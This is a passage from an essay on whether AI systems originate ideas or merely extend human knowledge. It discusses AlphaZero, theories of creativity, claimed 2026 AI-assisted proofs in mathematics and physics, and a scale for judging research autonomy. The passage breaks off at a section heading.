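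Human language contains structures that people first found in experience, and a model learns how these structures relate to one another. Archer and Wiltsche grant that there is "genuine intelligence at work" in this learning. But experience keeps correcting people's beliefs, whereas a model, they say, extends patterns within text. They argue that a model therefore cannot generate genuinely new relations between concepts, and they describe this limit as a structural boundary that more engineering will not remove.

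### Abilities that did not come from human examples

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is the cleanest test of whether a machine's ability has to come from human examples. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that the program was given the rules and no human games.

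For any position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a list of move probabilities, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulated lines of play, using p and v to decide which ones deserve attention. This search gives it an improved list of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

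l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The third, with a small constant c, discourages extreme weights. The improved network makes the next searches better, and those searches give the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program full of handcrafted human knowledge, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the other 72. During training it discovered on its own, and frequently played, each of the 12 most popular human openings. Resemblance to human work is therefore weak evidence of borrowing, at least where people and machines face the same problem.

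Removing human expertise also seems to have done no harm. Antikythera's *Other Minds* describes how DeepMind removed handcrafted heuristics step by step, from AlphaGo through AlphaZero to MuZero, while performance kept improving. If these programs had been multiplying human knowledge of the game, they should have played worse with less of it.

People still gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, a network whose layout matched the grid of the board, a limit on the length of games, and an exploration setting based on the typical number of legal moves. They also chose the games and defined winning. So AlphaZero is a counterexample to the idea that ability must come from human examples, but it fits Roitblat's description of anthropogenic debt almost perfectly. AlphaZero was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

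A defender can fairly say that the argument is about large language models, which do begin with human text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks puts them somewhere in between, because nobody wrote the successful attempts that it rewards. After enough of this training, the model no longer simply reproduces the distribution of human text. Shalizi partly anticipates this in a footnote, saying that developers can deliberately train a model towards a different distribution and that the possibilities are "huge". But in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell still call it a category error to treat large models as agents in the making.

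Turing observed that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments can receive at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, from each. Sixteen attempts at the egg puzzle, each marked right or wrong, therefore provide at most 16 bits. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens of text. By this measure, nearly everything in the model comes from the text, which supports the argument that its intelligence is borrowed from people.

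But a small amount of information can go a long way if the learner does enough work with it. A chess game has three possible results, so all of AlphaZero's training games together provided at most

44,000,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 70 million bits

which is about 9 megabytes, or the size of two or three songs on a phone. AlphaZero learned from its own searches as well, but no human game went into those either. It became stronger than any person by working out what followed from the rules, which is the kind of achievement Turing thought people overlook.

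For language models, then, the premise about human text is partly true. People's writing gives the models their starting point and probably most of their factual knowledge. How much of their skill at solving hard problems comes from later training is still disputed, but there is no good reason to assume that none of it does.

### What follows from setting the problem

The premise about problems and measures of success is mostly true of present systems, but it supports the conclusion much less than Roitblat supposes. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. A person who proved it would be answering someone else's question, in notation that others had invented, and other mathematicians would judge the proof by long-established standards. Riemann made a real contribution by posing the question, but we would still credit the proof to the person who found it.

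One of Roitblat's own examples suggests that a problem can still require insight after people have given it a clear structure, though he would object that only simple moves remain. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are cut off. They can't, because each domino covers one red square and one black one, and opposite corners are always the same colour, so the board now has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. The question was well defined from the start, but the solver still had to see, without being told, that colour mattered. Roitblat thinks models lack exactly this kind of insight.

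He says that a model could report this solution because people have published it, but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. The proofs of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction. Claude could not have copied the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because no proof was known. Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, though, so the insights in it were not necessarily all the model's.

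Roitblat's way of counting contributions is also flawed. Choosing the number of layers in a network doesn't show anyone how to solve a problem about eggs, while "adjusting the weights" covers billions of values that no person chose. One could write an equally lopsided list for a mathematician, with her parents, teachers, language, notation, textbooks, and the supervisor who suggested her thesis topic on one side, and a single entry for changes in the connections between her neurons on the other.

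A system can produce programs that nobody wrote even without a measure of success. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe an experiment in which a team at Google started with random strings of 64 bytes. A program repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as code in a very simple programming language, then separated them and put them back. Little happened for a long time, but after a few million of these interactions, strings appeared that copied themselves. People had designed the setting and the programming language, but they had not written the self-copying programs or rewarded anything for copying. These programs are extremely simple and tell us little about intelligence, but they do show that people can design all of a system's starting conditions without designing what it produces.

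Roitblat's argument is stronger for problems that nobody knows how to formulate. His example is climate change, where people disagree about whether to cut emissions, remove carbon or build flood barriers, and have no agreed test for whether the problem is solved. A system could be excellent at answering questions people have already defined and poor at working out what to ask. This would limit its autonomy and generality without making its answers any less its own.

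### People borrow too

The argument depends on the premise that whatever comes from people in this way only extends what they supplied, and "extends" is ambiguous. If it means that the system starts from human work and goes on from there, the premise is true but leaves open whether the system adds something original. If it means that the output contains nothing that was not already in the human work, the conclusion follows, but only because the premise assumes it. The argument seems persuasive because it is easy to accept "extends" in the first sense and then draw a conclusion that requires the second.

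If learning from others ruled out originality, people would not be original either. Newton learned numerals, geometry and Latin from others. Children learn to speak from the people around them, and scientists are taught what counts as a good experiment. Farrell and colleagues themselves emphasise that people have always depended on culture.

The best reply from the argument's defenders is that people add to the culture they inherit. Somebody had to invent the alphabet, and no outside civilisation gave humanity its first ideas. People built their culture by dealing with the world, whereas large models came later and were trained on the results. This is a real difference between humanity as a whole and today's models. But in making this reply, the defenders give up the claim that borrowing prevents models from originating anything. They now claim that people do both while models only borrow.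 Testing that claim requires examining what models produce, because the source of their abilities cannot settle it.

More generally, the origin of an ability is a poor guide to its limits. Natural selection shaped the human brain for surviving and raising children on the savannah, but people have used it to prove theorems about prime numbers. Nobody thinks evolution supplied those theorems. Similarly, a chess player can learn the game entirely from her father and then beat him.

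Archer and Wiltsche argue that the machine's case is different because experience corrects people and does not correct models. That may well explain some of the confident errors language models make, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit. When an agent runs a program and the program crashes, or a proof checker rejects a step, something other than text prediction has shown the model to be wrong. They could correctly reply that a proof checker is a human product and very different from perceiving a scratched car. But they propose a limit on new relations between concepts, and mathematics consists largely of such relations. People may have got their concepts from perception, but perception may not be necessary for every later use of them.

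Agüera y Arcas and Manyika start from nearly the same facts as the cultural-technology account but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They hold that intelligence has always been social, arising from cooperation and the division of labour among cells, people or machines. On that view, a system that has absorbed the work of millions of people is intelligent in a fairly ordinary way. Both men are senior figures at Google and so have an interest in the matter, but their point usefully corrects the picture of a lone human mind producing ideas without help.

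### The version that survives

Without the premise about extending, no version of the argument shows that present systems originate nothing. Its most careful defenders may not need that conclusion. Farrell and colleagues suggest that large models could reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not some day find things out as people do. They mainly argue that a large model is more like a library or a market than a person, and that we should study its effects on society accordingly. A model could fit that description even if it occasionally produced a new theorem.

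The remaining claim is that current AI systems depend on people. They started from human culture, they work mostly on questions that people raised, and people have decided what counts as success. If people stopped contributing, the systems might continue for a while and then run out of worthwhile things to add.

An analogy of Turing's makes this more precise. He compared a mind to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) and an idea to a neutron entering it. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough one it keeps growing. He thought that most human minds were "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they received, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Turing offered this as an image and admitted that it was not a convincing argument, but the arithmetic is helpful. Suppose each worthwhile idea leads, on average, to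 r further worthwhile ideas from machines. If r is less than 1, a single human idea eventually produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas, counting the original. With r = 0.5 the total is 2, and with r = 0.9 it is 10. In both cases the machines multiply what people put in, and the process stops unless people put in more. Yet when r is 0.9, nine of the ten ideas are the machines' own. A system can therefore be a multiplier in the sense of depending on people for its supply of starting ideas, and still originate most of what it produces.

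Nobody has measured r, and it probably differs greatly between mathematics, where a proof checker can reject bad ideas, and a field like history. Researchers could estimate it by having a large group of AI agents work for a year without new human writing or questions, then asking experts whether the agents' later ideas were still valuable.

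## Can present systems produce new ideas?

Ideas can be new to different degrees, and people who argue about whether AI has any of its own often have different degrees in mind. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as whoever first put wheels on a suitcase did. Exploratory creativity means finding something new within accepted rules, such as a chess opening nobody has played. Transformational creativity means changing the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. For example, 3 − 5 had no answer in arithmetic until people allowed numbers below zero.

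Boden thought AI could model all three. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she also expected AI to have less trouble generating new ideas than evaluating them.

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a more mathematical set of distinctions. Suppose weather stations stand 1 km and 3 km along a straight road. Estimating the temperature at 2 km is interpolation, because the place lies between the stations. Estimating it at 5 km is extrapolation, because the place lies beyond them but on the same line. Estimating it 4 km off to the side of the road is what Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls hyperpolation, generalising into a dimension in which the known examples do not vary. In general, let the known examples be points xᵢ and try to write the new point as a weighted sum

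x = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, with Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

A task is interpolation if its answer can be reached by combining known examples with weights between 0 and 1 (2 = ½·1 + ½·3). It is extrapolation if the combination needs weights outside that range (5 = −1·1 + 2·3), and hyperpolation if no weights give the answer. For example, no weighted combination of points on a straight road gives a point off the road.

Hyperpolation can work when the whole is simpler than the part we have seen. For example, a lamp beside a wall throws a patch of light with a curved edge. Someone who sees only the curve can work out that the light forms a cone, and then predict where it will fall on a book held in front of the wall. In symbols, the curve √(x² + 1) is a slice through the cone √(x² + y²) at y = 1. The cone's formula is simpler because it doesn't contain the arbitrary 1.

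*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that neural networks hardly ever interpolate in the geometric sense, despite the common complaint that they do nothing else. Suppose a new picture has a 99% chance of falling within the range already seen on each of 1,000 independent measurements. The chance that it does so on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Extrapolating in this sense doesn't make a network creative, so the geometry of pixels or words is a poor guide to the novelty of ideas. Conversely, familiar words can express a new idea. Ord notes that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible.

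The sceptical claim is that present systems can combine familiar ideas and explore spaces whose rules people have set, but cannot transform such a space or hyperpolate out of it. This is weaker than the multiplier claim, because origination only requires that people did not supply the idea, so a new combination counts. In 2024 Ord held a cautious version of the sceptical claim, partly because no general-purpose model appeared to have produced a new result in mathematics or science. That reason no longer holds, but a new result can come from an old kind of idea, so we have to look at the methods that produced it.

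### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, is about satisfying many constraints at once. The problem can be pictured as a large number of clocks, each with p hours on its face, and a list of requirements such as "clock 1 must be 3 hours ahead of clock 2". If all the requirements are compatible, the problem is easy, because once one clock is set, each requirement fixes the next. But if the best possible setting of the clocks meets only 99% of the requirements, a chain of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no unmet one, so this method soon sets clocks wrongly. Khot conjectured that in this case, when p is large enough, even finding a setting that meets 1% of the requirements is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

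OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. People had also been working hard on the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI's proof.

Proofs of this type turn a problem already known to be hard into a list of clock requirements. They do this with a code, a redundant way of writing a message that lets someone detect cheating by inspecting a few places. One standard choice, the Hadamard code, records whether each subset of a message's k yes-or-no answers has an odd or even number of yeses, which takes 2ᵏ entries. Another, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message, which takes 2 to the power 2ᵏ entries. For three answers, the Hadamard code has 8 entries and the long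 code has 256. For ten, the Hadamard code has 1,024 entries, and the number of entries in the long code is 309 digits long.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes messages with her first reactions. She called the central device "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and "some alien craziness". She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help. Three weeks later she had studied it with Khot, other leading experts and GPT-6 Astra. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces her lecture abstract, in which she described the innovation more calmly as "Hadamard with a noise test". In the lecture she explained where earlier attempts with the Hadamard and long codes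 had got stuck, and how the new code, which is built on trees, avoids their limitations.

A noise test makes small random changes to what is being inspected and checks whether the answers mostly stay the same. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of the methods in OpenAI's release, says the new device uses noise that rarely changes an honest answer but exposes a broad class of dishonest ones. The proof can then apply an existing theorem unchanged. Xie gives the device the top grade, "new", which means no precedent was found, even though its parts are classical. AI readers made these assessments from a limited search of the literature, so I would put more weight on Moshkovitz and her colleagues.

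The person who posed the problem and several of those who had worked on it longest went through the argument, and they are treating the code as new. An expert's surprise alone would be weak evidence, because the answer might come from a forgotten paper. Aaronson says the AI discovered the code. If he is right, a present system has originated a method, and the claim that current AI only multiplies human capability is false as stated.

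Whether the code also refutes the narrower sceptical claim depends on how one describes the code. It sounds like a transformation when described as "alien craziness" and like a combination when described as "Hadamard with a noise test". Human ideas also often seem less original once people understand them. On a strict reading, every proof that Lean accepts, whether by a person or a machine, is only exploration, because it follows from axioms people already had. A sceptic who wants the claim to be testable therefore has to say in advance which space a new idea must leave. If that space is the set of codes that specialists were trying, the new code is outside it.

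### Matrix multiplication and spanning trees

Multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. The standard method for n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n makes the work 8 times as large. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method in which doubling n makes the work only 7 times as large, which lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of refinement brought the exponent down to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI lowered it to 9/4, so doubling n makes the work about 4.76 times as large.

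The earlier records came from refining a small family of identities. Aaronson says the new bound came from "a completely different approach". It starts from the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3z + z². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, isolates and generalises the main trick, and it is simple enough to follow. Suppose you want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P₍c₊₁₎. Instead of doing c + 1 multiplications, multiply A by the c differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, then shift the results and add them. The middle terms cancel:

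Σⱼ zʲ⁻¹A(Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁) = AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎, summing j from 1 to c

You can read off AP₁ and recover the other products one after another. If c is large, there is also an empty stretch between the end of the first term and the start of the second. The trick uses this stretch to carry the useful part of one more product. So c multiplications give c + 2 results, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. By repeating this in many variables, Pass can reach any exponent above

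(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and as c grows it approaches (3/2)·(3/2) = 9/4.

Pass is a person, and his proof improves on OpenAI's in one respect, which is that it constructs a fast algorithm. The algorithm would be useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous. OpenAI's proof combined a framework that Strassen developed in the 1980s with a new trick about polynomials, and it showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. By Boden's scheme, most of OpenAI's method is combination and exploration, but it took a direction that had not produced a record in decades of work by specialists.

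In November OpenAI followed with a proof that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a minimum size proved separately, which is a contradiction. The best earlier lower bounds ruled out only methods using fewer than a constant times n² multiplications, which did not rule out an exponent of 2. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a system that only repeated the consensus of its training data would not have arrived at this result.

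The third case includes the clearest statement of who had the ideas. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length or cost, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that always finds one in time proportional to the size of the network. A method that uses random choices was already this fast, so the new one shows that the randomness is unnecessary. The best earlier method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

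Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that three researchers described their paper's main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked, simplified and clarified the result. Their statement is credible because researchers usually gain by claiming ideas for themselves. It is good evidence that the model originated the ideas, but it doesn't show how unusual they were.

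These results are among the most striking, so they may overstate what the systems can do. Xie's survey is broader, covering 38 of the 372 groups of problems in OpenAI's October release, though it also favours famous problems. Several of the proofs apply established methods in new settings. One applies a 1983 theorem about maps to a question about infinite groups, and another applies a 2009 theorem about circuits to number theory. Xie also found methods that earlier authors had published and the AI had not cited. Some techniques seemed new, but none amounted to a foundational theory that would reorganise a field. On this evidence, the systems, like nearly all mathematicians, often combine existing methods, sometimes produce a new construction, and have not yet produced a new branch of mathematics.

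### A theory of gravity that no proof checker can settle

Ord's explanation of how evolution moves beyond existing forms suggests why mathematics came first. Altering a string of DNA is an easy way to specify an organism unlike any before it, and the environment then tests the result. Models can likewise write any argument in a formal language, however strange, and have a proof checker test it. Ord thought the main obstacle for generative models was judging quality far from known examples. A proof checker removes that obstacle because it checks unfamiliar arguments as reliably as familiar ones.

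Physics has no equivalent. In late November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, which he produced by working with Astra over roughly 400 million tokens. Physicists have tried for about a century to reconcile general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum theory. VentureBeat reports that the preprint proposes a quantum version of gravity in empty space, using intersecting light cones (the paths light can take to and from an event). Chandrasekaran claims that the proposal recovers Einstein's equations in the appropriate limit and the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole. Because it leaves out matter, it is not a theory of everything, though some headlines asked whether Astra had found one.

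The preprint remains unverified and contested. Lean could in principle confirm that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of nature. The preprint must recover known formulas, but doing so is fairly weak evidence because the answers were already available to both the author and the model. A successful new prediction would be much stronger evidence, but the effects of quantum gravity are usually far too small to measure. The preprint might contain a transformative idea or a mistake, so at present it should not count as evidence for either side.

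### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

In a thought experiment usually credited to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, researchers train a model only on texts written up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The experiment is meant to test for the highest kind of originality.

Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was already in print. He had published the idea that a falling person does not feel their own weight, and had concluded from it that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in the 1850s, and Italian mathematicians had since developed ways of calculating with them. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to this mathematics. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory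 predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein still had to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time, and find equations for how matter produces that curvature. One can therefore describe the theory as a combination of existing parts, although it transformed physics as much as any idea has.

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen cut-off date. A team led from the University of Zurich trained a family called Ranke-4B, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, mainly to help historians study how people of the time wrote and thought. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger model, talkie, from about 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested it on programming in Python, which its texts could not have described. Given some examples, it wrote a few correct programs, mostly single lines or small changes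 to the examples.

The programmer Michael Hla ran a test closer to Hassabis's question, using a small model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it the results of landmark experiments and asked it to draw conclusions. Some answers suggested that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly about what it wrote.

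A failure in such an experiment shows very little. Leading models train on many trillions of tokens, compared with talkie's 260 billion, and old books contain few of the worked solutions that help modern models reason. Developers cannot make up the difference with modern text, because it already contains Einstein's ideas.

A success would be more informative, but only with precautions. Misdated books and modern introductions to old ones can leak later knowledge into the training data, and talkie's developers found that this had happened. Prompts can leak it too, because someone who selects the three experiments that turned out to matter from the thousands published at the time has already done part of the discovering. Someone who reads 1,000 answers and picks the one that most resembles relativity has also done part of it, since that choice supplies about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000).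 A fairer test would have the model rank its own theories by how well they fit the data available in 1911, including Mercury's orbit, before any physicist looked at the theories.

Researchers already have a cleaner version of the experiment in mathematics. Any open problem is a test with today as the cut-off date, and no hindsight can leak in because nobody knows the answer. The systems of autumn 2026 solved many such problems. But an open problem is already stated precisely, whereas nobody in 1911 had asked which equations relate matter to the curvature of space and time.

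### Questions and concepts

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) repeats a saying among mathematicians that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures, and the greatest write definitions. Someone proving a conjecture knows what to aim for and can tell when they have succeeded. Posing a new question requires judging whether the answer would be worth having, and it may take years to find out if that judgment was right. A new definition is even harder to judge, because it can be correct and still lead nowhere.

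Computers produced worthwhile questions long before language models. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. It discarded any conjecture that failed on known examples or followed from its earlier conjectures. Graffiti conjectured that the average distance between points in a connected network is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988, and other mathematicians published papers on some of its other conjectures. People had chosen the quantities that Graffiti compared, which limited the conjectures it could propose.

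In the mid-1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM seemed to form concepts. It started from basic ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, then primes. Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which small changes to a program often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. When he took AM further from the areas where this worked, it stopped finding much of interest. This is a good reason to check whether a system's new concept was already almost present in the notation people gave it.

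There is little evidence on whether current models can come up with good research questions. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask ChatGPT what to investigate, but that doesn't show whether its suggestions were any good. This autumn's famous results add little, because people had posed the problems. McBurnett quotes the mathematicians Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who expect AI to enlarge the space in which people can ask new questions. That is a forecast, and Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July.

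The new code in the Unique Games proof is a modest sort of concept, a new mathematical object with its own definition. One sign of a good concept is that it is useful beyond its original purpose, and at least one of the AI's devices has been. Xie took a lemma (a supporting result) from a proof about circuits with three layers of logic gates and used it to obtain a limit on circuits with any fixed number of layers.

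Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, thinks definitions are the main thing still missing from mathematics. McBurnett reports him saying that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". In early December, Alpöge announced results on many major problems in number theory. He wrote that the key had been to search for "the right definition", and that finding it felt like "finally being able to meet the integers for the first time". If Claude found that definition, it may be the best example so far of a machine forming a deep concept. But Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, looked for the definition on 8 December and could not find it in any form he could read.

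## Autonomy: who chooses, guides and checks the work

An AI system's autonomy is how much of the work it does without a person, including choosing the question, dropping unpromising approaches and checking the answer. This is separate from whether the system originates ideas. An agent that translates contracts overnight is autonomous but doesn't need a new idea. A model that suggests one decisive step in a mathematician's proof may originate something with very little autonomy.

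### Six steps of research

We can divide research into six steps: choosing the problem, choosing a strategy, finding the key idea, carrying it out, checking the result and explaining it. At first, a supervisor usually picks a doctoral student's problem and suggests a method, and the student does the calculations. Over the years the student takes over the other steps, and colleagues eventually expect the student to choose questions without being prompted. We can judge an AI system's autonomy the same way, by asking which steps it did without help.

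The scale is rough because researchers often change strategy halfway, and something they notice while carrying out a proof may matter more than the original plan. The hardest step also differs from problem to problem, so naming the steps a system did is more informative than counting them.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, draws a simpler distinction between automating cognition and cognitive autonomy. People automate cognition when they put abstractions they already have into software, by writing rules or training on examples, and the software applies them to tasks people used to do. A system with cognitive autonomy would set its own goals and handle situations nobody had prepared it for. When he first drew the distinction, in the early 2020s, he classed nearly all existing AI as automated cognition.

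Some recent results fit neither category well. A model that finds an unknown algorithm for a problem somebody gave it has done more than apply human abstractions, but it hasn't set itself a goal. Chollet's idea of autonomy combines handling the unfamiliar with deciding what to do, and a system might be good at one and poor at the other. The six steps keep them apart, since finding a key idea tests the first ability and choosing a problem tests the second. (Whether present systems could form goals of their own is a further question.)

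### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann's hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the usual statement concerns the places where a certain function equals zero, and it gives the best possible control over the count of primes. One equivalent version uses a weighted count. For every prime p, and every power of p up to X, add the natural logarithm of p:

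ψ(X) = Σ log p, over all prime powers pᵏ ≤ X

For X = 10 the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 7.8. As X grows, ψ(X) stays close to X, and the hypothesis limits the difference to not much more than √X. When X is one trillion, for example, the limit is about 30 million, or 0.003% of X.

People chose this problem long ago. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, had planned to attempt it since he was a student. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he had been combining two very different ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting. He then guided the work to a situation in the real problem that resembled the simplified one.

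So the strategy was largely his, though he had some indirect help from another company's AI. He recognised a form of an older method in a result from OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics. His timeline starts with that result on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November.

The older method comes from the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who used it around 1970 on a related problem in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Suppose you want to show that an equation has few solutions. You build a polynomial of degree D that is zero at every solution, and you make it zero m times over at each one, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when you count repeats, so the number of solutions, N, obeys

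N ≤ D/m

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100 solutions. The method therefore needs a large multiplicity m. Mathematicians find the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Ideas from the simplified setting led to a replacement, a chain of many theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries, and each lift would fill part of the role of multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain would need √X lifts to handle primes up to X, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would astonish his fellow mathematicians. He says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

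Alpöge's employer gains from praise of Claude, but he had wanted to prove this theorem since childhood and had strong reason to keep the credit. He also specifies which parts were his.

Claude did much of the detailed work too. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof relies on, so he can't have directed every step Claude took there. He and Claude then formalized the argument in Lean.

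Checking the proof required very little human mathematical judgement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein reports running four machine checks on the proof's 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo, all without errors. One used a second, independently written kernel (the core program that accepts or rejects each step), which checked 1,484,729 definitions and results. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the checks, but the kernels determined the outcome. People still had to confirm that the five final theorems state the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, and Rubinstein explains why they do.

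The explanation is unfinished. Alpöge released only the formal proof because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page working draft for human readers, written with AI tools from three companies. The draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, none of which it proves outright, and relies on the Lean version for the rest.

### A lattice version of the Standard Model

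The second case is from physics, where Nathaniel Craig's paper describes how he and an AI model divided the work. The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating the forces as small corrections, but this method fails for questions such as where the proton's mass comes from. They study those questions on a lattice, a grid of points that represents space and time. Physicists had never managed to put the whole Standard Model on a lattice.

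The difficulty arises because the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. On a grid with spacing a, the most natural equation for a massless particle with momentum p contains the term

sin(ap)/a

A particle appears wherever this is zero. It is zero at p = 0, as it should be, and also at p = π/a, because of the grid. With two zeros in each of four dimensions, the grid has 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one, and half of them have the wrong handedness. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to remove the extra particles, but their method did not determine a phase, an angle that affects the result of every calculation. Martin Lüscher worked out how to choose the phase consistently for simpler theories, such as those resembling electromagnetism.

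Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, extends this to the Standard Model by comparing the grid with finer and finer ones. Take a series of small changes to the force fields that ends where it began, and let T₀ be the change in phase that the original grid requires along the way. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the corresponding phases on the finer grids. Each comparison gives the ratio of one phase to the next, and when you multiply the ratios the intermediate phases cancel:

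(T₀/T₁) · (T₁/T₂) · … · (Tₙ₋₁/Tₙ) = T₀/Tₙ

If Tₙ approaches 1 as the grid becomes finer, the comparisons together give exactly the phase the original grid requires. The hard part is proving that this happens for every such series of changes.

Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports that Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in all the necessary cases. He says in his acknowledgements that GPT-6 Astra was "essential to this result". He proposed extending Lüscher's work by refining the grid. The plan went through several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts and ended in what he calls an "Astra-led proof". Craig then extensively rewrote Astra's text.

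This makes it hard to tell who had the key idea. Craig came up with the refinement strategy but couldn't make it work. The missing piece may have come from Astra, from the physicists Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, or from Craig himself after he had read a failed attempt. Finding out would require the record of their exchanges.

Craig and his colleagues proposed ways to test the result, and Astra carried them out. One was to write a formal version in Lean. AI agents, rather than people, then reviewed whether the formal statements matched the mathematics. Lean can't test the physics, so the team also tried a similar construction in two dimensions and derived the result again by a different route.

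The best outside evidence is *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) by Edward Witten, a leading theoretical physicist. Witten writes that Craig "overcame the difficulties" with several new ideas, and he gives a variant of the construction that another physicist, Hsu, found independently. Witten's wording also shows that science normally credits the named author, no matter who or what supplied the missing step.

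### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

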